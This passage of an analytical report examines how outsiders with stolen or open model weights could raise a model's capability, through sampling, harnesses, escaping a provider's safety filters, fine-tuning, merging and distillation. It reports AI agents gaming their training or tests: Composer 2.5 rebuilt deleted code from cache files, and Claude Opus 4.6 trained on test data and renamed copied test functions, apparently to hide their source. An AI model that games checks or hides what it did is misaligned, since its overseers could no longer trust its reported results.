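| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

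We can infer little about the effect of a tenfold increase in compute from the two software benchmarks, which look insensitive to extra compute, because their budgets less than doubled. HealthBench is a better example of a task where more reasoning doesn't help, since a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems. Gains also differed greatly between models.

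Cybersecurity is the most worrying case for stolen weights. On a set of 71 security puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A test with a smaller token limit would therefore underestimate what a patient operator could do with the same model.

### Repeated sampling

An operator can also run the model several times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

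$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model answers correctly one time in five ($p = 0.2$) and makes ten independent attempts ($k = 10$), the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it can mislead when $p$ is an average over many problems. A model that scores 20% on a test might solve half of the problems 40% of the time and never solve the others. Ten attempts would then raise its score to about 50% instead of the 89% the formula gives, and more attempts would not raise it above 50%.

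The operator also has to recognise the correct answer among the ten. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from producing a correct answer, and lists ways to solve it, such as running the code, testing it or checking a proof. Repeated sampling is very effective with a good checker, but many checkers accept some wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that these errors hardly matter with a few attempts but cap the success rate with many.

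To see why, suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, and the operator uses the first answer it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, the ceiling is 71%. Ten attempts reach 69%, so an eleventh would add almost nothing. A perfect checker would give 89% after ten attempts and close to 100% after thirty.

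Without a checker, the operator can take a majority vote, choosing the answer the model gives most often. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is correct 75% of the time. If the model picks the right one 40% of the time, the same vote is correct only 25% of the time. Voting makes the model more consistent, which helps if its most common answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) distinguishes the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, which keeps rising with more samples, from the accuracy of a vote, which levels off. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that more samples do not guarantee steady improvement under majority voting.

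Taking the most common answer from many samples can give the correct result even when the model is right only 20% of the time, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. With enough samples, the correct answer will be the most common if eight wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, but not if a single wrong answer comes up 30% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a checker helps by letting models submit many answers to the same question and counting the question as solved if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when the model got software feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not. The 9-point figure overstates the gain for a real operator without a checker, who would not know which submission to use.

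Newer models tended to benefit less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the most recent models did worse when the team split a fixed budget into ten short attempts than when it used the whole budget on one long attempt. This probably favors developers, whose products already let models reason for a long time in a single attempt.

### Better harnesses

A harness determines which files an agent can read, how it edits them, what it remembers and when it checks its work. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested how much this matters with ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On ProgramBench, an agent has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which it can run as often as it likes. The strongest model of each family scored as follows:

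| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (little more than a command line) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| NanoHarness (the researchers' own) | 50.25 | 51.35 |
| OpenCode (open-source product) | 51.68 | 52.48 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's product) | 52.33 | 52.76 |

The researchers built NanoHarness by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent, so they could measure the effect of each part separately. Proper tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points with Qwen. Subagents, which are additional runs of the model with fresh memory, added 5.9 points when the researchers gave each one a job suited to ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Subagents with generic software-engineering roles made the results worse. A component that shortened the agent's history to save tokens lowered the score by 4.9 points, presumably because it removed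 details the agent needed later.

One of the ProgramBench tasks was to recreate jq, a program for processing data. In mini-SWE-agent, the model ran the original 133 times and wrote a program that passed 25% of the tests. With the same weights in NanoHarness, the model wasted less effort on trivial details. It ran the original only 43 times, and its program passed 68% of the tests.

Adding software around a model does not always improve its results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

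On more routine programming work, strong models seem to depend less on the harness. Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same in both. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three general-purpose harnesses on a corrected version of the same benchmark. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, a weaker model. The choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in which tasks the agents solved.

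This is the best evidence against the idea that a good harness can greatly improve a model's performance, but the test was almost too easy to show a difference in success rates. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved around 96% of the tasks, so even a perfect harness could have added only about four points. The harness still had a large effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, so an operator with limited hardware could have done twice as much work by choosing the first.

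How far different harnesses agree about which models are best also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this agreement as 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

Outsiders have done best with harnesses built for a narrow task. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on analysing spatial biology data, which records where in a tissue sample each measurement comes from. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 61.7% in a specialised harness from Latch. The same people seem to have made the benchmark and Latch's harness, which may have given that harness an advantage, but its 13.6-point lead over Claude Code is large.

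A second example was independently verified. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few solved examples. In late 2025, the small company Poetiq built what ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the test, calls a refinement loop. The software makes a model generate candidate solutions, checks them and uses the results to improve the next round. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54%. Google's own system for long reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had held the record at 45%, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

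Poetiq's result cost about $31 per puzzle, 38 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro by itself. But it was more accurate than Deep Think, the developer's best product at the time, and cost less than half of Deep Think's $77. Poetiq, an outsider, did this without Gemini's weights. Someone who held a copy of the weights could run the same kind of loop on their own machines.

The method also carried over to other models. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost, and later 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without any adjustments for that model. The Decoder noted that the GPT-5.2 score did not yet come from the official semi-private test. The method may not carry over to other tasks. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles include solved examples, and any rule that fails on them must be wrong, but few real problems offer such a check. ARC Prize described the refinement harnesses it had seen as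 specific to one domain.

### Filters and refusals

A hosted model can fail a task because the service refuses to attempt it. Some refusals come from the model's post-training. Others come from separate filters on the developer's machines, which block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A copy of the weights includes the trained refusals but not the filters.

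Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's own programming model with its rivals, shows how refusals can lower a benchmark score. OpenAI's safety filters refused five Terminal-Bench tasks with GPT-5.4 and three with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored every refusal as zero. GPT-5.4 got 66.5% overall. Without the filters, it would have scored about 70.6% ($66.5\% \times 86/81$), assuming that Cursor used 86 tasks, as McFadyen and colleagues did, and that the model would have solved the refused ones at its usual rate. OpenAI reported 75.1%, so refusals explain perhaps half of the gap, and the rest probably comes from differences in harness and settings.

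Filters can do far more damage when the whole task looks suspicious. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team wanted to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and first tried hosted frontier models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the team tried one unnamed American model, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names two, Claude Opus and Fable.

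Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log never had to leave its systems, as they would have with a hosted model even if the filters had allowed the requests.

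The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has since used the episode to argue that open models will dominate AI security work. The Next Web points out that this view suits a company whose business is hosting open models. In its original statement, Hugging Face was more restrained and said the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The company published no comparison of the models' work, so there is no way to know how much better the hosted models would have done without the filters. That difference didn't matter for this task, because even a weaker model would be more useful than one that refused to do the work.

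GLM-5.2 was a lawful download, and Hugging Face mentioned no changes to the model's weights. A thief with a stolen frontier model would also escape the developer's filters, and would start with a stronger model. The trained refusals would remain unless the thief changed the weights. In either case the outsider gains an advantage only over the product that customers use, because the developer can run its own copy without filters.

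### What the developer can do with the same weights

Developers build harnesses too, and don't always publish them. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, xAI's Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on a software benchmark in xAI's own harness than in the public SWE-agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, found that developers' reported scores for Claude and Gemini models were consistently 2% to 4% above the best open-source results. The survey attributed the gap to prompts, selection among candidate answers and extra computing.

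Cursor's tests show the same pattern, with one exception. OpenAI and Moonshot reported higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than Cursor could get in its own harness. The exception was GLM-5, for which Z.ai reported 56.2% and Cursor got 59.6%. That difference is about three tasks and could easily be luck.

A secret harness is less of an obstacle for outsiders because some of the best harnesses are sold commercially. In the ProgramBench tests, both Chinese models scored highest with Claude Code, an American competitor's product. Claude Code would presumably work with a stolen model too.

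A developer can also train the model to suit its harness, which an outsider cannot do without changing the weights. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same harness its customers use, on a mix of tasks that reflects their most common requests. A company with millions of users has plenty of data on what they ask for and where agents get stuck, so it can fix problems in the next version of the harness or the model, while someone with a copy of the weights sees only the failures that occur in their own use.

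Developers also soon adopt techniques that succeed outside. ARC Prize expects general-purpose refinement loops to move into the developers' own services, but it expects specialised knowledge and checkers to remain valuable in individual applications, which is where Latch succeeded.

The developer also has far more computing power, but it has to share this among its customers and keep the price of an answer reasonable. An outsider with one valuable problem can spend much more on it than the developer would in an ordinary product. This advantage is limited for a thief with little hardware. In the earlier example, a $40-an-hour server with 100 conversations in progress produced 18 million tokens an hour. At that rate, a single attempt with a budget of 10 million tokens would take just over half an hour and cost about $22. The true cost would be lower, since the budget also counts input tokens,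 which are cheaper to process. Ten attempts at each of 100 problems would cost up to $22,000 and keep the server busy for about three weeks. A criminal group could afford that to search for security flaws, but it could not do the same for thousands of customers.

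## Finding different weights that do as well or better

A better harness leaves the model unchanged. An operator has to change the weights to change what the model itself computes, and someone with the original file has a very good starting point for finding better ones.

### The search problem

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights the operator holds, and let $S(\theta)$ be the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gets on some test. The operator wants new weights $\theta'$ such that

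$$S(\theta') \ge S(\theta_0) - \delta$$

The margin $\delta$ is the largest drop in score the operator will accept. If $\delta = 0$, the new weights must score at least as high as the old ones, and if $\delta$ is negative, they must score higher.

The answer depends heavily on the choice of $S$. Suppose further training raises the programming score by 20 points and lowers scores in three other subjects by 10 points each. A programmer who tests only code would judge the new weights much better, while someone who averages all four subjects would judge them slightly worse, because the average falls by 2.5 points.

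### Different numbers, same model

Some solutions are worthless because they only rewrite the old model. Take a tiny network with two units, each of which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight, adds a constant, replaces a negative result with zero and passes the rest on:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\,2x) + 5\max(0,\,x-1)$$

For $x = 2$, the output is $12 + 5 = 17$. If the operator swaps the two units, the stored list of numbers changes from (2, 0, 3, 1, −1, 5) to (1, −1, 5, 2, 0, 3). Every position now holds a different number, but the output is still 17 because the order of addition doesn't matter. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general identity for a layer of any width. A layer with $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent orderings. For 1,000 units, that number has 2,568 digits.

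The operator can also multiply a unit's incoming numbers by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. This leaves the output unchanged in the example, but not with some other activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

None of these rewritten versions can score higher than the original on any test, but someone who compares the files number by number could mistake them for different models. To score higher, the operator needs weights that compute a different function.

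### How near the better weights are

Guessing billions of weights from scratch is hopeless, but guessing near a trained model turns out to be surprisingly productive. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random numbers $\epsilon$ to all the weights of a model and measured the chance of a gain of at least $m$:

$$P\big[S(\theta_0 + \epsilon) \ge S(\theta_0) + m\big]$$

In the Qwen2.5 family, this chance rose with model size. Gan and Isola then tried up to 5,000 random changes to the weights, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and took a majority vote among the 50 altered models. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the vote raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 10.8% to 63.6%.

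Some of these gains are superficial. On school mathematics problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by 19.0 points by correcting the format of answers that were already right, and by 12.3 points by getting the model to solve problems it had previously got wrong. The changes that helped most with one task also tended to hurt performance on others.

A reply from October by Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, casts doubt on whether the new weights matter at all. They left the weights unchanged and gave each voter a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, added to the model's output scores. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.7% for altered weights with the same number of guesses and voters. Most of the benefit seems to come from variety,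 selection and voting, so an operator could get it with the original weights.

Dufour and colleagues also averaged 50 altered copies into a single model, which scored 62.0%, slightly below the original. This is roughly what one would expect, because the average of 50 independent random changes is only about 14% as large as one of them ($1/\sqrt{50}$), so averaging mostly leads back to the original weights. Finding a single set of clearly better weights usually takes training, or a collection of models that others have already trained.

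### The available routes

| Route | Data | Computing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | A large body of text or code | Often very high | The weights |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good answers | Hours on one accelerator for a small model | The weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with an automatic checker | High, because the model must attempt each task many times | The weights, and machines on which to run the tasks |
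| Merging | Only a test of the result | Almost none | The weights of several related models |
| Choosing among checkpoints | A test | Enough to run every candidate | Each candidate's weights or endpoint |
| Distillation | Another model's answers | Similar to fine-tuning | The teacher's endpoint, and weights for a student |

**Continued pretraining** resumes the first stage of training with new text, usually from one field. The software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

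$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

**Supervised fine-tuning** reduces the same sum on example questions with good answers, but counts only the answer tokens. It needs far less data than pretraining.

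Both kinds of training take much more memory than running the model, because the software also stores the direction and recent history of each weight's changes. By a common rule of thumb, full training needs about 16 bytes per weight. A model as large as Kimi K2 would therefore need 16.6 terabytes, or 118 of the 141-gigabyte accelerators. Moonshot recommends 16 of them for running the model. Operators with less hardware can use a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional tables alongside them. A variant of LoRA works with 4-bit weights, so even someone with a compressed leak like Miqu can train it.

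**Reinforcement learning** starts with a task whose result a program can check. The model makes several attempts, and the software gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ and compares it with the average reward $\bar r$ of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

It then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the tokens of attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. If all eight succeed or all fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The operator therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

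**Merging** combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Averaging can go wrong even when the models compute the same function, as the two orderings of the two-unit network do. Averaging their numbers gives $f(x) = 8\max(0,\,1.5x - 0.5)$, which turns an input of 2 into 20 instead of 17. Averaging works best for models with a recent common ancestor, whose units still line up. NovelAI's leaked model descended from the public Stable Diffusion, and Miqu from Llama 2, so hobbyists had many related models to merge them with. A thief with a secret model of unique design could merge it only with other checkpoints of the same model.

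**Choosing among checkpoints** needs no training at all if other people have done it. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 public derivatives of four open-weight models and looked for little-known ones that beat the most downloaded:

| Family | Maths, best popular model | Maths, best obscure model | All tasks, popular | All tasks, obscure |
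|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

Picking the highest of many scores favours lucky models. If 1,000 models all had a true score of 83%, and each answered its own 500 questions, the best would still score about 88%. Luck of that size can't explain Llama's 96.0 or Mistral's 80.7, but it could explain the gains of about a point elsewhere in the table.

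The search takes little computation. Kahana and colleagues gave every candidate the same few questions, immediately cut the field to 100, and used the remaining questions to test the survivors. With an average of 50 questions per candidate, the method typically found a model ranked about third in its family. For 2,000 models, that is 100,000 questions, compared with 5 million for a full test. The method depends on many people training the same model, so it works much better after a public leak than after a theft that the thief keeps secret.

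### Composer 2

The best-documented case of an outsider improving on a large developer's weights was lawful. On 19 March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model it had trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

Cursor began by comparing K2.5 with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 came first on knowledge of programming libraries (83.2% against 79.2% and 68.9%). It came second, behind DeepSeek, at tracking changes to a file and at predicting the text of Cursor's private code. It also ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the models' scores as programming agents because later training can change those drastically.

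The first stage was continued pretraining on mostly code data, followed by a short round of fine-tuning. To check that this would improve the results of later reinforcement learning, Cursor gave versions of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of the same pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after the first stage earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning.

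In the next stage, reinforcement learning, K2.5 attempted realistic programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with the tools it would have in the finished product. The reward depended mainly on whether the code worked, but also on its style, with a penalty for wasted effort. Another term penalized large shifts from the model's earlier probabilities.

K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9.

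CursorBench consists of tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. They are larger and vaguer than those in public tests, with a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Since the code is private, other developers are unlikely to have trained on it. But Composer 2 had trained on similar tasks in the same harness, so some of its 25-point gain over K2.5 probably reflects familiarity with Cursor's way of working. Its gains were smaller on public benchmarks.

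Cursor's reinforcement learning run raised the success rate of the best of several attempts along with the average, so it seems to have put new solutions within the model's reach. This is evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to pick solutions it could already reach by trying many times. If that view were right, someone with the original weights could get much the same result from repeated sampling.

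### How much of the work was Cursor's

Cursor's launch post presented Composer 2 as the company's own model and didn't mention Kimi. Within hours, a developer called Fynn inspected the Cursor program's requests and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", as VentureBeat reported. Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of inspection, and Cursor soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. An identifier is only a label, so the question wasn't settled until Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss". Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

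Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, defended the claim to authorship by saying that Moonshot's base model, K2.5, accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute and Cursor's further training for the other 75%. The Decoder reported the 25% as a share of pretraining, but VentureBeat and eWeek both give it as a share of total compute.

In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint. This time 85% of the compute budget went to Cursor's own training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. That is $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$ times the base model's share, so Cursor nearly doubled its own training compute. Starting from Moonshot's weights saved Cursor only 15% to 25% of the total compute, but it also saved the work of designing and pretraining a huge model.

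Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on CursorBench 3.1. Composer 2 had scored two points lower, but on version 3 of the test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, gives the gain as 11.0 points, which would put Composer 2 at 52.2 on version 3.1. The blog is a weak source, but its figure fits the other evidence better than a two-point gain does. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of programming agents, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, each in its maker's own harness.

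Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two main changes to the training:

- **More and harder tasks.** As the model improved, it solved most of its training problems and had less to learn from them. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass.
- **Hints at the point of error.** A final reward says little about which of several hundred steps went wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, the software inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the model's probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce the improved probabilities without the reminder.

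The synthetic tasks also taught the model to cheat. In one, it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct missing code. Cursor caught these tricks with monitoring agents. An operator who watched only the rewards might have mistaken the rising score for growing skill.

### Models trained from LLaMA

Cheap fine-tuning of another company's weights took off in March 2023, just after LLaMA leaked. For less than $600 in total, researchers at Stanford generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and trained the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on them to make Alpaca. In the researchers' own blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. Later that month, a team from several universities trained Vicuna from the 13-billion-weight version on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, most of them with ChatGPT.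 They reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4 on 80 questions.

Academic researchers could get LLaMA from Meta by applying, so building Alpaca and Vicuna did not require the leak, though people often describe them as products of it. The leak mattered more afterwards, when hobbyists with a copy could use LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training on a single graphics card. The Vicuna team first published its model as differences from LLaMA's weights, because Meta's licence did not allow it to share the full weights. Anyone with a leaked copy could add the differences and get Vicuna.

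In May 2023, researchers at Berkeley found evidence against the claims of near-equality when they trained a series of similar models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results at first, but targeted tests showed little or no progress towards ChatGPT's performance on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but had not gained its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding examples.

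Alpaca and Vicuna were still much better than raw LLaMA at following instructions. But Meta had released LLaMA as a text predictor with almost no post-training, so it was easy to beat.

### Agents that do the training

AI agents can now do some of the work for which Cursor needed a research team. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model (up to 4 billion weights), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 accelerator. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code. Nearly all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning.

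| Model | Weighted average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Pretrained models, with a few solved examples | 18.1% |
| After training by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1% |

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, without any training, produced two thirds of the best agent's improvement. Much of what the agents achieved was therefore probably getting the models to answer in the right format. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent. Progress has been quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 9.9% about six months before Opus 4.6. Agents released since then would presumably do better.

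Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of function calling (also called tool calling), while Google's own post-trained version scored 67%. The agent was training for only this test, whereas Google had to make a model that was good at many things. Another agent-trained model scored 91% on the same test, against 84% for its developer's version. In a third case, the agent-trained model scored 33% on science questions and the developer's version scored 31%, a difference that could easily be chance.

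The 89% could also reflect undetected cheating. The function-calling test is public, and part of it is misleadingly labeled "train". GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used that part for training, in runs with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating and replaced the score of any run it caught with the untrained model's score. The 89% run must therefore have passed, but they acknowledge that the check can miss cases. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. In one of those runs, it had renamed copied test functions, apparently to hide where they came from.

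For someone with stolen weights, the low price may matter more than the scores. Each attempt cost at most about $30 in accelerator time. But the models were tiny compared with a frontier model, and the agents did not have to manage hundreds of accelerators at once.

### Students that rival their teachers

Someone without the weights can try distillation. A student that only copied its teacher's answers would also copy the mistakes. To do better, the operator can discard wrong answers, collect the best of many attempts, or continue with reinforcement learning after the student has caught up. In a small example, Gan and Isola trained Qwen2.5-3B on answers from their 50 voting copies of the same model. The student scored 84.3% on school mathematics, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 79.8% for the original model.

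Whether this happens with frontier models is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation only appear to match the originals, on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) disagrees in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He tested Z.ai's GLM 5.1 on ten security scenarios based on flaws that he and his colleagues had found, including one at a large American bank. GLM 5.1 did better overall than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. The flaws were not public, so GLM 5.1 could not have memorised them.

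This is good evidence that GLM 5.1 was strong at that kind of work, although the test had only ten scenarios, all from one source. It is much weaker evidence about distillation, because Lebovic relies on other people's allegation that Z.ai distilled Opus 4.6. Even if it is true, GLM's other training could explain its lead. He also found that the newest American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1.

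### Improving a stolen frontier model

No published case shows an outsider retraining a stolen frontier model. Cursor could choose among three base models, had Fireworks as a partner to run the model during reinforcement learning, and could run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers in each of its clusters. A thief has to train whatever model was in the file, without hiring a partner who might recognise it. A well-funded state could build most of this infrastructure itself. A criminal group would probably have to settle for LoRA and a modest set of examples.

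Most of the large gains were also in one field. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" and couldn't write poems. He was explaining the choice of training data, and Cursor has published no scores outside programming, so nobody outside the company knows how much general ability K2.5 lost. Mixing general text into the training data can limit this loss. Losing the ability to write poems hardly matters to an intruder who wants a model only to find security flaws, but it would matter to a company or state that wanted to replace the developer's general-purpose product.

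A frontier model may also have less room for improvement, because its developer has already used the same methods on it. Cursor's further training used about three times as much compute as training K2.5 had. If a stolen model had taken ten times as much compute as K2.5, the same amount of further training would add only 30% to its total. In tests by Kahana and colleagues, the best derivative of Mistral-7B made 68% fewer errors in mathematics than the popular model, while the best derivative of the stronger Qwen2.5-7B made only 23% fewer. But the best derivative of Llama-3.1-8B made 76% fewer, from a starting score of 83.2, so a high score doesn't always leave little to gain. Composer 2.5, which was trained from the same checkpoint as Composer 2, also improved substantially on it.

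An unfinished checkpoint would be much easier to improve. Even basic fine-tuning would make a stolen raw text predictor far more useful, and the thief could truthfully claim to have beaten the stolen version. The PostTrainBench results suggest that the fine-tuned model could still fall well short of the developer's finished one. Developers keep training too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 later in 2026, and Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch instead of relying on K2.5.

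## Measuring whether an outside copy is better

Two test scores are rarely enough to tell whether a model that outsiders have retrained or given a new harness beats the developer's. The answer depends on which of the developer's models they compare it with, which software runs each model, how many tasks the test has, and how many versions they tried before choosing one. Nobody has published a careful comparison between a stolen frontier model and its developer's copy. The real cases below come from models that outsiders obtained and retrained lawfully, but the same statistical reasoning would apply to a stolen one.

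### Choosing the baseline

The leaked version is the easiest baseline, because whoever holds the file can run it next to the new model with the same settings. People without the file can't repeat the test. Anyone who pays can test the developer's current product, but only together with the developer's filters, settings and hidden software. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they can't check a claim to have beaten everything the developer has. They couldn't test the uncompressed original of Miqu either.

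A fine-tuned model can score lower than the model it was trained from. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. Vicuna, whose makers reported that it came close to ChatGPT, scores 93.9, while the LLaMA model they trained it from scores 99.9. Stable Beluga 2, which Stability AI fine-tuned from Llama 2 and released two days after it, scores 116.8, while Llama 2 scores 113.6. The 90% ranges overlap widely in both pairs, so the index doesn't show which model is better. But it gives no evidence that Vicuna gained general ability along with its more polished answers.

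### How long a lead lasts

Since September 2024, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. If an outsider improves a frontier model by $g$ points and the developer improves at $r$ points a year, the lead lasts

$$12 \times \frac{g}{r} \text{ months}$$

A 5-point gain would therefore last $12 \times 5/14 \approx 4.3$ months. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 points in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 four months later.

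This estimate assumes that the stolen model was the best in the world when it was stolen, that the developer keeps up with the average pace of the frontier, and that the outsider makes no further improvements. It also assumes that the trend continues. Epoch AI fitted the trend to 13 record-setting models released up to June 2026, and faster progress since then would shorten the lead.

Developers improve their models at different rates. Moonshot's models rose from 140.6 points with Kimi K2 in July 2025 to 157.3 with K3 a year later. At that rate, a 5-point lead over Moonshot would last 3.6 months. Mistral's Medium series gained 7.2 points between May 2025 and April 2026, so the same lead over Mistral would last about eight months. Progress also comes in jumps. DeepSeek released V3, which scored 133.1 points, on 26 December 2024. Twenty-five days later it released R1, which it had trained further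 from V3 and which scored 139.7. Anyone who had spent those 25 days improving V3 by 5 points would still have scored below R1.

The outsider's own training also takes time. Cursor's Composer 2 came out 51 days after Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 2 points in that time, so a 5-point improvement over the base would be a lead of only 3 points at release, and that lead would disappear about two and a half months later.

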